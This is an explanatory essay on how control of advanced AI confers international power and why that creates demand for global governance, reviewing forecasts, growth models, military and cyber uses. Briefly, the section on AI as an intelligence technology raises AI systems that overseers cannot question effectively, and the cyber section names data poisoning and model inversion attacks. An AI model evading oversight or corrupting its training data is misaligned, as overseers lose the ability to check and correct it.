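# How Control over Advanced AI Confers International Power and Creates Demand for Global Governance

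## Advanced AI, international power and the argument in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the capacity of machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing a program, translating a contract or finding a weakness in a computer network. Governments now treat the most capable AI systems as a matter of foreign policy, alongside weapons, energy and trade, because they expect a lead in AI to bring wealth and power. Some scholars and policy researchers also argue that states need common rules because rivalry over AI endangers everyone, including states that take no part in it. Their argument concerns advanced AI, which means systems at or beyond the current frontier of general capability, including hypothetical ones that would match or exceed people at most cognitive work.

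### Frontier models and what goes into them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays, a general model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering legal questions and summarising reports. A model at the frontier in January can be well behind it by December because more capable models have been released.

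To make an AI model, a developer starts with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and has computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts text, code and images well. A second stage, reinforcement learning, gives the model tasks and strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This stage has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It works less well where success is hard to define or slow to appear, such as in choosing a new research direction.

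The main inputs to advanced AI are chips, electricity, data and skilled people. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Developers install them in enormous numbers in data centres that need their own large supply of power. "Compute" is the usual word for this processing capacity. Many leaders of AI companies believe in scaling laws, the idea that performance improves at a predictable rate as models, datasets and compute grow. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal notes that other researchers doubt these laws will improve the technology as much as its makers hope.

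In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe points out that training a model costs far more than any single use of it, often by orders of magnitude, and that such cost structures favour a few large suppliers. But heavy use is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts median daily usage per researcher at the company at $2,400 in October 2026, at list prices, and 90th-percentile usage at $23,000. A government that obtained a frontier model for free would still need a great deal of compute to use it across an economy or an army.

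### Who builds them

Most frontier models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. The American leaders in late 2026 are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all released new flagship models within ten days of each other that November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models in 2026 up to 18 November from the three American leaders and Meta, another large American developer: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta.

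The leading AI models are closely matched. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, ranks Fable 5.2 first when the model runs at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62 points, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

All the November models on TecAdmin's list are closed, meaning that customers use them over the internet while the developer keeps the parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models without permission. With a closed model, the company decides who can use which version. For example, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic limits access chiefly to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

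Segal's national figures are older but show the same two countries leading. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe 3. GPU cluster performance measures what AI chips can do when they work together. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's total, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented.

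Private money pays for most AI development in the United States. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024. In nuclear physics and space exploration, by contrast, public money paid for most of the work, and the state owned much of the resulting technology.

The newest measurement of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's latest results. Recent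 models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Those two figures reached the public through the news site The Information, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats them.

The measure favours work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Inside OpenAI, agents working on their own completed only 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, though this was up from 23 per cent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam treats such company data, which give much shorter task lengths, as a better guide than the benchmark curve.

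### Anarchy and the two senses of power

A court can have a company's property seized if the company breaks a contract, but states have no such court above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. In Dafoe's account, no higher authority can make and enforce laws, so every state's last recourse is force. Anarchy in this sense does not mean chaos, since states sign treaties and keep many of them, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether they do. The United Nations Security Council can authorise the use of force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so it cannot compel the strongest states.

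Dafoe counts the roughly $2 trillion that the world spends each year on its armed forces among the costs of anarchy. He also observes that, under anarchy, agreeing on a goal may not be enough to achieve it. Nobody wants a nuclear war, yet the nuclear powers have never reduced the world's arsenal to the low hundreds of warheads.

"Power" can mean either resources or influence over outcomes. Resources are the things a state owns, such as soldiers, money, factories, chips and AI models. Influence is the ability to get other states to do what they would not have done otherwise. Tables of national strength list resources because they are easy to count, but resources do not reliably produce influence. The United States had far greater resources than North Vietnam and still could not prevent the fall of South Vietnam.

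Segal's figures on models and GPU clusters measure resources. Whether those resources give influence depends on the other side's options. Suppose a small country's hospitals and tax office run on a foreign company's model, and the company threatens to cut off the service in a tax dispute, a possibility Segal raises. If the country has no substitute, it may give way. If it can move to an open-weight model within a week at tolerable cost, the threat has little force, even though the company has the same chips and models in both cases. In this argument, international power means this kind of influence held by one state over others.

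The power a government gets from a company's model depends on its control over the company. According to Segal, the Communist Party clearly commands China's technology firms, even where their interests diverge. In the United States, the relationship between the government and AI companies is unsettled. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A count of American models therefore overstates what the American government can do with them, though nobody has measured by how much.

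### What governance covers

Governance includes more than what governments do. Dafoe uses "AI governance" descriptively, to mean the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and normatively, to mean the hope that these lead to good decisions. A norm can restrain states without a treaty, as the taboo on using nuclear weapons has done since 1945. Company rules that no parliament voted on are also governance, such as the checks Anthropic applies to would-be users of Mythos 5.2.

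Private arrangements can give outside researchers access to an AI company, but the company sets the limits. In a case from autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders must largely take the result on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that legal requirements for independent audits are still being developed in the United States, so organisations like METR get access only when a company allows it.

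The economic concept of an externality helps identify which institution should handle a problem. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours. Dafoe proposes tracing how far the externality reaches and then asking whether any existing body covers that territory and subject, represents the people affected, and has the competence and influence to change behaviour. Self-driving cars pass this test fairly easily because the people at risk are mostly other road users in the same country, and traffic safety agencies already exist. No comparable agency exists for an AI system whose failure or misuse harms people in fifty countries. Global governance means norms, laws and institutions that work at that scale. It does not require a world government, and it includes multilateral arrangements, which are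 standing agreements, forums or organisations among three or more states.

### The argument in five premises

The case for international rules on advanced AI runs as follows, with the fifth step as its conclusion.

1. The effects of AI will be very large.
2. AI capability, and control over AI, give a state power over other states.
3. Competition for that power imposes risks on everyone.
4. No single state can remove those risks alone.
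5. Therefore international arrangements are needed.

Dafoe's chapter contains all five in some form, though he is cautious about the last. He writes that strong global institutions for powerful AI would have no historical parallel and "ultimately may be required".

Premise 1 concerns the size of AI's effects and leaves open whether they are good or bad. Dafoe calls AI "transformative" if it radically changes welfare, wealth or power, and forecasts of when that might happen differ widely. Premise 2 covers both capability and control, and an actor can have one without the other. Capability is having good AI and using it well. Control is the ability to direct what AI systems do, deny others their use, or withdraw use already granted. The Netherlands builds few frontier models, but it matters to American controls on chip exports because it is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced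 chips.

The third premise can hold even if the second is false. States compete for what they believe gives power, and Dafoe regards it as beyond doubt that the great powers believe AI does. If they are wrong, they may still run the risks of a race, but for less power than they expected. The fourth premise also has support that does not depend on rivalry, since the harm from an AI accident or a criminal's misuse of AI can cross borders even if no state is trying to dominate another.

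Premise 4 is that the steps a state can take "alone" leave part of the danger in place. A state can slow its own developers or try to stop a rival by force, and Dafoe lists both among the unilateral ways out of a race. "Needed" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It can mean that states would be better off with common rules, that they want them, or that they will manage to create them. Under anarchy, the first two can be true without the third. The conclusion also assumes that global governance would do less harm than the dangers it is meant to reduce. Dafoe warns that a remedy for anarchy could concentrate too much power in one place, at worst as global totalitarianism.

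Each premise has its own opponents:

- Premise 1: those who see AI as a normal technology, such as the commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, who trusts market indicators over the word of people in the industry.
- Premise 2: those who hold that power comes from using AI widely more than from building or controlling the best models, a view on which, by Segal's account, many middle powers have pinned their hopes.
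- Premise 3: those who think that competition brings safety, provided that the right state wins it.
- Premise 4: those who expect a leading state, or the developers' own safeguards, to contain the danger without a treaty.
- Premise 5: those who grant the danger but think international rules unenforceable, or fear the authority that could enforce them.

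## Why the scale of AI's effects matters more than its novelty

The argument for international rules starts from the premise that AI's effects will be very large. People often defend that premise by saying that AI is unprecedented, which is a different claim and a weaker reason to act. Many unprecedented things matter little, and some of the greatest upheavals in history came from technologies that had familiar kinds of effects.

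A government might prioritize a technology over its other business for any of four reasons: its novelty (how little it resembles what came before), its scale (the total change it makes to people's lives), its speed (how soon that change comes), and its irreversibility (how hard the change would be to undo).

### Novel trifles and familiar upheavals

Self-driving cars gave a new form to the trolley problem, an old family of thought experiments about sacrificing one person to save many. Programmers had to consider what a car should do if it could save its passengers only by hitting pedestrians, and a well-known study, the Moral Machine experiment, put such dilemmas to the public. Dafoe, in the opening chapter of Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, finds the question engaging but "largely irrelevant to the work needed to improve human well-being", because cars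 almost never face such a choice. Although sabotage is an old crime, a hacker who took over a whole fleet at once could kill far more people.

The effects of steam and electricity were large but not new in kind. Earlier machines had already put craftsmen out of work, moved trades to new places and enriched their owners. Steam did the same on a far larger scale. A minister in 1800 who prioritized only new kinds of problems could easily have overlooked the Industrial Revolution.

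Speed and irreversibility make a large effect more important. The faster a big change comes, the less time laws, schools and firms have to adjust, and if the change is irreversible, mistakes are permanent. In a September 2020 essay, Dafoe lists urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change among the harms of the combustion engine. Early warning is most useful for harms like climate change, which later governments cannot simply reverse. Speed and irreversibility matter little when the effect is small, as when a dance craze spreads worldwide in a week or someone burns a shopping list.

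### Dafoe's definition and his three lenses

Dafoe counts AI as transformative if it radically changes welfare, wealth or power. AI that radically shifted power from one state to another would therefore qualify even if average incomes stayed the same. He also cites a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, which requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both definitions are based on the size of AI's effects, regardless of whether those effects are new in kind.

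Dafoe then describes three lenses for viewing AI, each of which places it in a class of older inventions. As a general-purpose technology, AI belongs with printing, steam and electricity, which were useful in many activities and prompted further inventions in them. Such technologies usually make economies grow, but they also take income and standing from some people, who may fight back. The results have ranged from minor protective rules to revolutions. The peaceful and military uses of these technologies are hard to separate, which makes arms control difficult, and states compete over them because they add to national strength. Dafoe stresses that these implications are "not novel to AI", so policymakers can learn from how earlier societies coped.

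AI is also an information technology, like writing, the telegraph and radio. It can turn hours of video of a public square into a record of who was there, when, and what they did. It is hard to predict whether this will strengthen governments or their opponents. The telegraph and radio ended much of the independence of ambassadors and ship captains, because their superiors could now give them orders from far away, while the printing press and modern encryption made central control harder. Information is also hard to keep from rivals, who can sometimes catch up much faster just by learning that something can be done, or roughly how.

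The last lens treats AI as an intelligence technology, an innovation in the ability to solve cognitive tasks. Dafoe includes in this class simple tools, such as the abacus and the dictionary, as well as bureaucracies, markets and the military general staff, which can act with some independence. Those who rely on such bodies have always had trouble controlling them. Enron's managers used complex accounting to misrepresent the company's performance, and President Kennedy struggled with his military chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Societies responded with oversight, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and Dafoe thinks AI researchers could draw on that experience.

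AI also departs furthest from precedent here. A company's owners may know less than its managers, but they can usually work out what to ask. Dafoe warns that with a vastly more intelligent AI system, people might not even know what to ask or where to look. He considers this lens the most revealing of the three and the least developed in the literature, so history offers the least guidance on what may be the most consequential problem.

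The historical record is only partly reassuring. People's lives did not obviously improve after the Neolithic Revolution, when they took up farming. They did improve after the Industrial Revolution, but Dafoe suggests this may be because machines made human labour more productive and states needed educated, supportive citizens. AI could weaken both conditions if it mostly replaces labour. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually. He expects unusually profound change if AI comes to replace human labour in most fields, with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as the closest analogues. Even this extreme scenario has precedents for its scale, though two cases are very few to learn from.

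### The case for priority

A large effect does not by itself make a problem the best use of the next official's time. The case for priority needs four premises:

1. There is a real chance that AI will be transformative within the period a government can plan for.
2. The difference between handling it well and handling it badly would be very large.
3. Few people are working on the problem compared with its size, so extra work still achieves a lot.
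4. Work done early achieves more than the same work done after companies, ministries and armed forces have settled their positions.

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe expects advances in AI to be among the most consequential global developments of the coming decades, and calls AI governance new and relatively neglected. The claim of neglect is now the most dated of these, since AI has become a regular subject of foreign policy. But attention has not always led to action. As late as May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* criticized the US federal government for doing nothing concrete about transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

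Dafoe uses the history of nuclear weapons to argue for starting governance work early. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others anticipate a dangerous arms race. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed international control in 1945 and 1946, much depended on details that nobody could have foreseen, including quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, was possible only because brilliant technical experts such as Robert Oppenheimer were available to work on it. Dafoe concludes that a detailed blueprint written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that trying to write one trains the people a government will later need. Since the Acheson-Lilienthal plan failed, the episode is better evidence that preparation is useful than that it is enough.

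To see how the premises fit together, suppose an official can spend one budget on either of two problems. The numbers in this calculation are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| | Familiar problem | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harm arises | 100% | 10% |
| Size of the harm | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of the harm that the budget prevents | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.1 | 1 |

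The last row is the product of the other three, none of which measures novelty. Money spent on AI prevents ten times as much expected harm, and the two choices would tie if the chance of the AI harm fell to 1 per cent. Neglect and timing both affect the share prevented. The choices would also tie if so many people already worked on AI that the extra budget prevented only 0.1 per cent of the harm. If waiting five years halved the original share, the benefit would fall from 1 to 0.5.

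The calculation has two weaknesses. If the assumed harm is large enough, the method can justify almost anything, even when the probability of harm is minute. It also leaves out what the public loses if the precautions prove unnecessary. Suppose the official prevents the harm by restricting AI, and the public loses 2 units from the restrictions if the danger never arises. The chance of that is 90 per cent, so the expected loss is 1.8, more than the benefit of 1. Training inspectors or running safety tests would waste far less, so the argument supports such preparation much more readily than heavy restriction.

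### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely discussed challenge to forecasts of sudden upheaval by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. The title misleads many people, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In a July 2026 keynote, published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. He and Kapoor accept that AI's effects will be very large, but deny that the effects will be sudden or that people must lose control of the technology.

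In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around them. They expect the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and kept the rest of the factory much as it was, which brought little benefit. It took them about 40 years to learn that electric power could be delivered wherever it was needed, and to rearrange buildings, training and hiring around the production line.

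Their evidence on AI comes from the gap between test scores and real-world use. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old, but the difference between trying a tool and working with it remains. More recently, Narayanan's team compared the accuracy of AI agents with their reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same task right every time. Over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

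This is good evidence that some effects will lag behind capability, but weaker evidence that all of them will, because the sepsis tool and the electric factory both depended on large organisations changing how they worked. Dafoe compares AI to the same class of technologies and expects its political and economic effects to arrive faster than most of theirs did. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions.

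Misuse is the clearest exception to the slow timetable. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. In their reply later that month, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Thompson agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They conceded that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability, and on how well society prepares.

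For years, free automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human can match, and defenders have benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall a period when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and they expect real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids. They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as paying experts who report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to keeping dangerous AI out of circulation because they think open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

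Accepting their view would change what governments do about AI more than how much AI matters. Narayanan says the claim holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves its own successors. He doubts that such AI would quickly bring superintelligence, because outside limits would remain, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years. A government that agreed with him would still want to know early if he was wrong. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor said they planned to turn their agent leaderboard into an early warning system for such discontinuities.

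### How far the forecasters disagree

Forecasts for advanced AI in 2026 ranged from a couple of years to a couple of decades. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years, "and possibly sooner". His company benefits when people believe its products are powerful, but he also wrote that slowing development would likely be good if it could happen in an orderly way. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project slightly shortened their timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

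The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments). It repeats questions to see how opinions change. In 2026, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert still expected a great deal, giving a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.

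These forecasts differ partly because they cover different things. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen long before AI can replace people in most other jobs. When Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades, they mean changes across the whole economy.

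Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because members of the same panel also give different answers to the same questions. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the panel reached agreement, its members would still be very unsure. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise its report after critics found an error in how it had framed one question.

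Narayanan and Kapoor consider such numbers a poor basis for policy. The title of their July 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance*, calls probabilities of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". In summarising their view, the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) notes that an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from many past fires, but nobody has a comparable record of past AI revolutions. The lack of such a record is a serious problem for anyone choosing between 5 and 15 per cent. It matters less to the case for cheap preparation, which in the invented example needs only a chance above 1 per cent.

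They have also made testable forecasts, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that AI models had overtaken the median member of the public by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters, with an average error of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. In a spring 2026 tournament, an AI forecaster came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions. Their forecast held in these tests, but the models used were well behind those of late 2026.

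### Acting on guesswork

Governments that regulate early can get the danger wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of encryption, which American officials feared would hide criminals from the police, so they restricted its export and proposed that every product include a way in for the government. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges a similar worry that fear of speculative risks may have led to too much regulation of nuclear energy.

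The same paper warns that delay is also risky. It treats transformative AI within ten years as a real possibility and its capabilities as deeply uncertain, so it proposes that governments build the capacity to respond to many scenarios before they know which one they face. Narayanan and Kapoor would object much less to this than to licensing every model. They do not oppose all new law either. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not cover rules on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

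A forecast can also be wrong in its details and still identify the right problem. In the late 1920s, some military analysts believed that unstoppable bombers would soon drop poison gas on cities and change the nature of war. Dafoe notes that they were wrong about the date and the weapon. But they had grasped the strategic logic of the nuclear age, in which one state can destroy another's cities and the victim cannot prevent it. While a government that took the forecast literally would have bought gas masks, one that asked how states could live with weapons no defence could stop would have been working on the problem that became central in 1945.

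One successful forecast, chosen in hindsight, shows only that such foresight is possible. Dafoe adds that confident predictions of nuclear apocalypse proved false. The bomber case is a reason to prepare for types of problem, such as an attack that outpaces every defence, without relying on predictions of a particular year or machine.

### What novelty is still good for

Novelty does help predict how hard a problem will be to govern. In Dafoe's account, the further a new issue is from any competent and legitimate institution, the harder it is to adapt one or build another. For example, a road safety agency that starts regulating self-driving cars must learn to use fleet-wide crash statistics and test software in simulators, but it can keep most of its staff and legal powers.

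A larger gap can block even a plan that would clearly benefit the public. Dafoe describes an attempt to offer old books free in digital form at local libraries. The technology was ready and someone was willing to scan the books, but no institution was able to approve the project. Congress did not update copyright law, and the Justice Department was uneasy about a court settlement that would have allowed only one company to do the work.

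Sometimes people have not agreed on what an institution should aim for. American courts use software to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes, and the news organisation ProPublica reported that one system wrongly labelled black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. Researchers later proved that if recorded crime rates differ between two groups, an imperfect system cannot equalise every common measure of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose which kind of error matters most. Judges had always made such choices, but mostly without stating them, so nobody could audit them.

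Rival great powers have no authority above them, and they disagree about what one should achieve. Whether they would give up any advantage in AI to create one depends partly on how much power they expect AI to bring them.

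## How AI capability adds to national power

A capable AI model gives a government influence abroad only when someone uses it for something that another government wants or fears. These uses fall into four groups: economic output, military force, intelligence and cyber operations, and persuasion. In each group, it is easier to show that AI can perform a task than to show that its use changes how other states behave.

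### Economic output

AI could make a country's workers and researchers more productive, so that its economy grows faster than its rivals' economies. Its government could use the extra wealth to buy weapons or lend money, and could offer or withhold access to its large market. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, uses simulations to estimate how much growth AI might bring.

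Sytsma imagines two versions of the same economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people to work and do research but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems do whole jobs on their own at least as well as people, and a firm that needs more workers can run more copies. Output in Tool World is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

where K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology, and α is 0.35. Agent World adds a term for AI workers:

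Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of AI agents and ω is how much work each one does relative to a person. Suppose an economy has 100 million workers and adds 50 million agents that each do the work of two people. Its effective workforce doubles, and output rises by about 57 per cent even if capital and technology stay the same.

The number of AI agents depends on compute. The simulated economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on computing hardware, and the price of that hardware falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a floor. Agents also do research, so technology improves faster, although new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. More output pays for more compute, which runs more agents, which produce more output and ideas.

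Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Average growth was 1.8 per cent a year without AI, 2.0 per cent in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World. The report's main figure, 3.8 percentage points, is the difference in growth between Agent World and Tool World. Both scenarios describe the same economy, so the figure does not measure how far a country that leads in AI would pull ahead of one that trails.

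A few runs with explosive growth also raise the averages. The median difference in growth is 2.6 percentage points. If two economies started at the same size and grew at 5.8 and 2.0 per cent a year, one would be about 2.1 times as large as the other after 20 years. Sytsma's average ratio for 2045 is higher, at about 3.6, because Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger in some runs. Tool World comes out ahead in 2 per cent of runs, usually because agents are inefficient and compute is scarce.

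The result depends most on how many agents a unit of compute can run. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and calls the range highly speculative. The simulations assume that the agents are safe, that they can fully replace people, and that nobody resists their introduction, so the results are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

Faster growth improves a country's position only if its rivals grow more slowly. If every large economy entered Agent World together, all would be richer and their ranking might barely change. But a gap could open even between two countries that both use AI. Agent World's growth advantage exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045 when agents make up more than 90 per cent of researchers, but is only marginal when they make up 10 to 50 per cent. The model covers only one country, so it cannot show whether a slower-growing country would copy a faster-growing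 one's methods or buy its services.

Sytsma estimates, with much uncertainty, that reaching Agent World a year earlier would be worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP. Governments would want that money whether or not it improved their standing abroad. Wealth is also an imperfect guide to the threat a country can pose. In *National Power After AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Daniels and Chang (2021) point out that Japan in 1938 had about half the American population and a tenth of the American national product, yet built a navy that challenged the United States in wartime.

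### Military force

AI can help armed forces by speeding up weapons research, improving planning and supply, or reducing the number of people needed to operate equipment. The added military strength gives a state influence if another government changes its policy to avoid a war it expects to lose or find too damaging.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), uses submarines as an example. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research into undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 navies would have a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, sensor science would be fifty years ahead of where it was once expected to be when that submarine retired. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles deter attack because an enemy cannot find and destroy them before they fire.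 A state that could find them could threaten their owner much more credibly.

The tenfold increase is an illustrative assumption. AI might design a sensor in an afternoon, but a navy would still have to build it, test it at sea and install it throughout an ocean. Sytsma also lists the time needed for real-world experiments as one factor that could slow even superintelligent researchers.

The evidence that armed forces use AI is stronger than the evidence that it helps them win. For example, Segal reports that the United States used Claude in Iran but does not report any effect on the fighting. To judge the effect, an analyst would need to know what the model did, what staff officers would have done without it, and whether the difference affected the fighting.

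Pruet and colleagues also interviewed senior national security figures, who often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. Retired general Jack Shanahan saw a different obstacle in the conflicting claims decision-makers hear, that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. A commander who believes either claim is unlikely to use AI well.

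If militaries absorb AI, Daniels and Chang expect a country's population size to matter less. Defence planners might count autonomous systems and domestic supplies of AI chips as they once counted soldiers and potential recruits. That would help rich countries with ageing populations, including the United States, China and Japan, though they would benefit less if the systems failed in combat. Daniels and Chang warn that many AI models are hard to interpret and that an enemy can make them malfunction with specially designed images or sounds, so an army also needs people who can test them.

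### Intelligence and cyber operations

AI can read intercepted messages, search satellite images and estimate what a foreign government will do next. The advantage is clearest in a negotiation. Suppose one state demands a tariff of 2 per cent but is secretly willing to accept 5. If the other side learns this, it can hold out for 5 per cent and get it without making threats.

The United States already has enough compute to produce vast amounts of analysis. In early 2026, Pruet and colleagues estimated that the country had more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. Running the most sophisticated reasoning models of the time, these chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. But they saw no qualitative change yet in the foundations of national power. They thought either the models were not capable enough or people had not found the right ways to use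 so much output. An intelligence agency with a million reports on a rival would still need to work out which one is right and persuade a minister to act on it.

An attacker with access to another country's computers can steal information, disable systems, or threaten to disable them. Theft does not require the victim's cooperation and often goes unnoticed. Threats are harder, because a government that wants to prove it can shut down a rival's power grid may have to reveal how, and the rival can then repair the flaw. Better cyber capability may therefore give a country more information in peacetime and an advantage in war, but not many concessions through threats.

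Pruet and colleagues say that one of the main technical uncertainties for international security is how far AI will reduce the resources needed for cyberattacks. If skilled attacks come to require few resources, small states and criminals could benefit more than great powers, which can already carry them out. The effect also depends on how defenders use the same models.

The states that use AI most may gain the most from it, but they may also have the most to protect, because wide use gives attackers more targets. Daniels and Chang describe data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from, and model inversion, in which an attacker works out from a model what its training data contained. A ministry that trains a model on classified files may therefore create a new way to steal them.

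### Persuasion

A state might also use AI to change what a foreign public believes, so that the public presses its government to act as that state wishes. Daniels and Chang imagine that China could decide its best chance of absorbing Taiwan was to invest heavily in AI-written propaganda, an approach they call winning without fighting.

In 2021, the leading example of machine-written text was OpenAI's GPT-3. CSET research suggested that it could be especially effective at disinformation when a skilled person guided it and edited its output. Models have improved enormously since then, but a disinformation campaign needs more than good writing. People have to see the message, its effect has to last until they vote or protest, and the government has to care what they think. Rivals can also use AI to reply.

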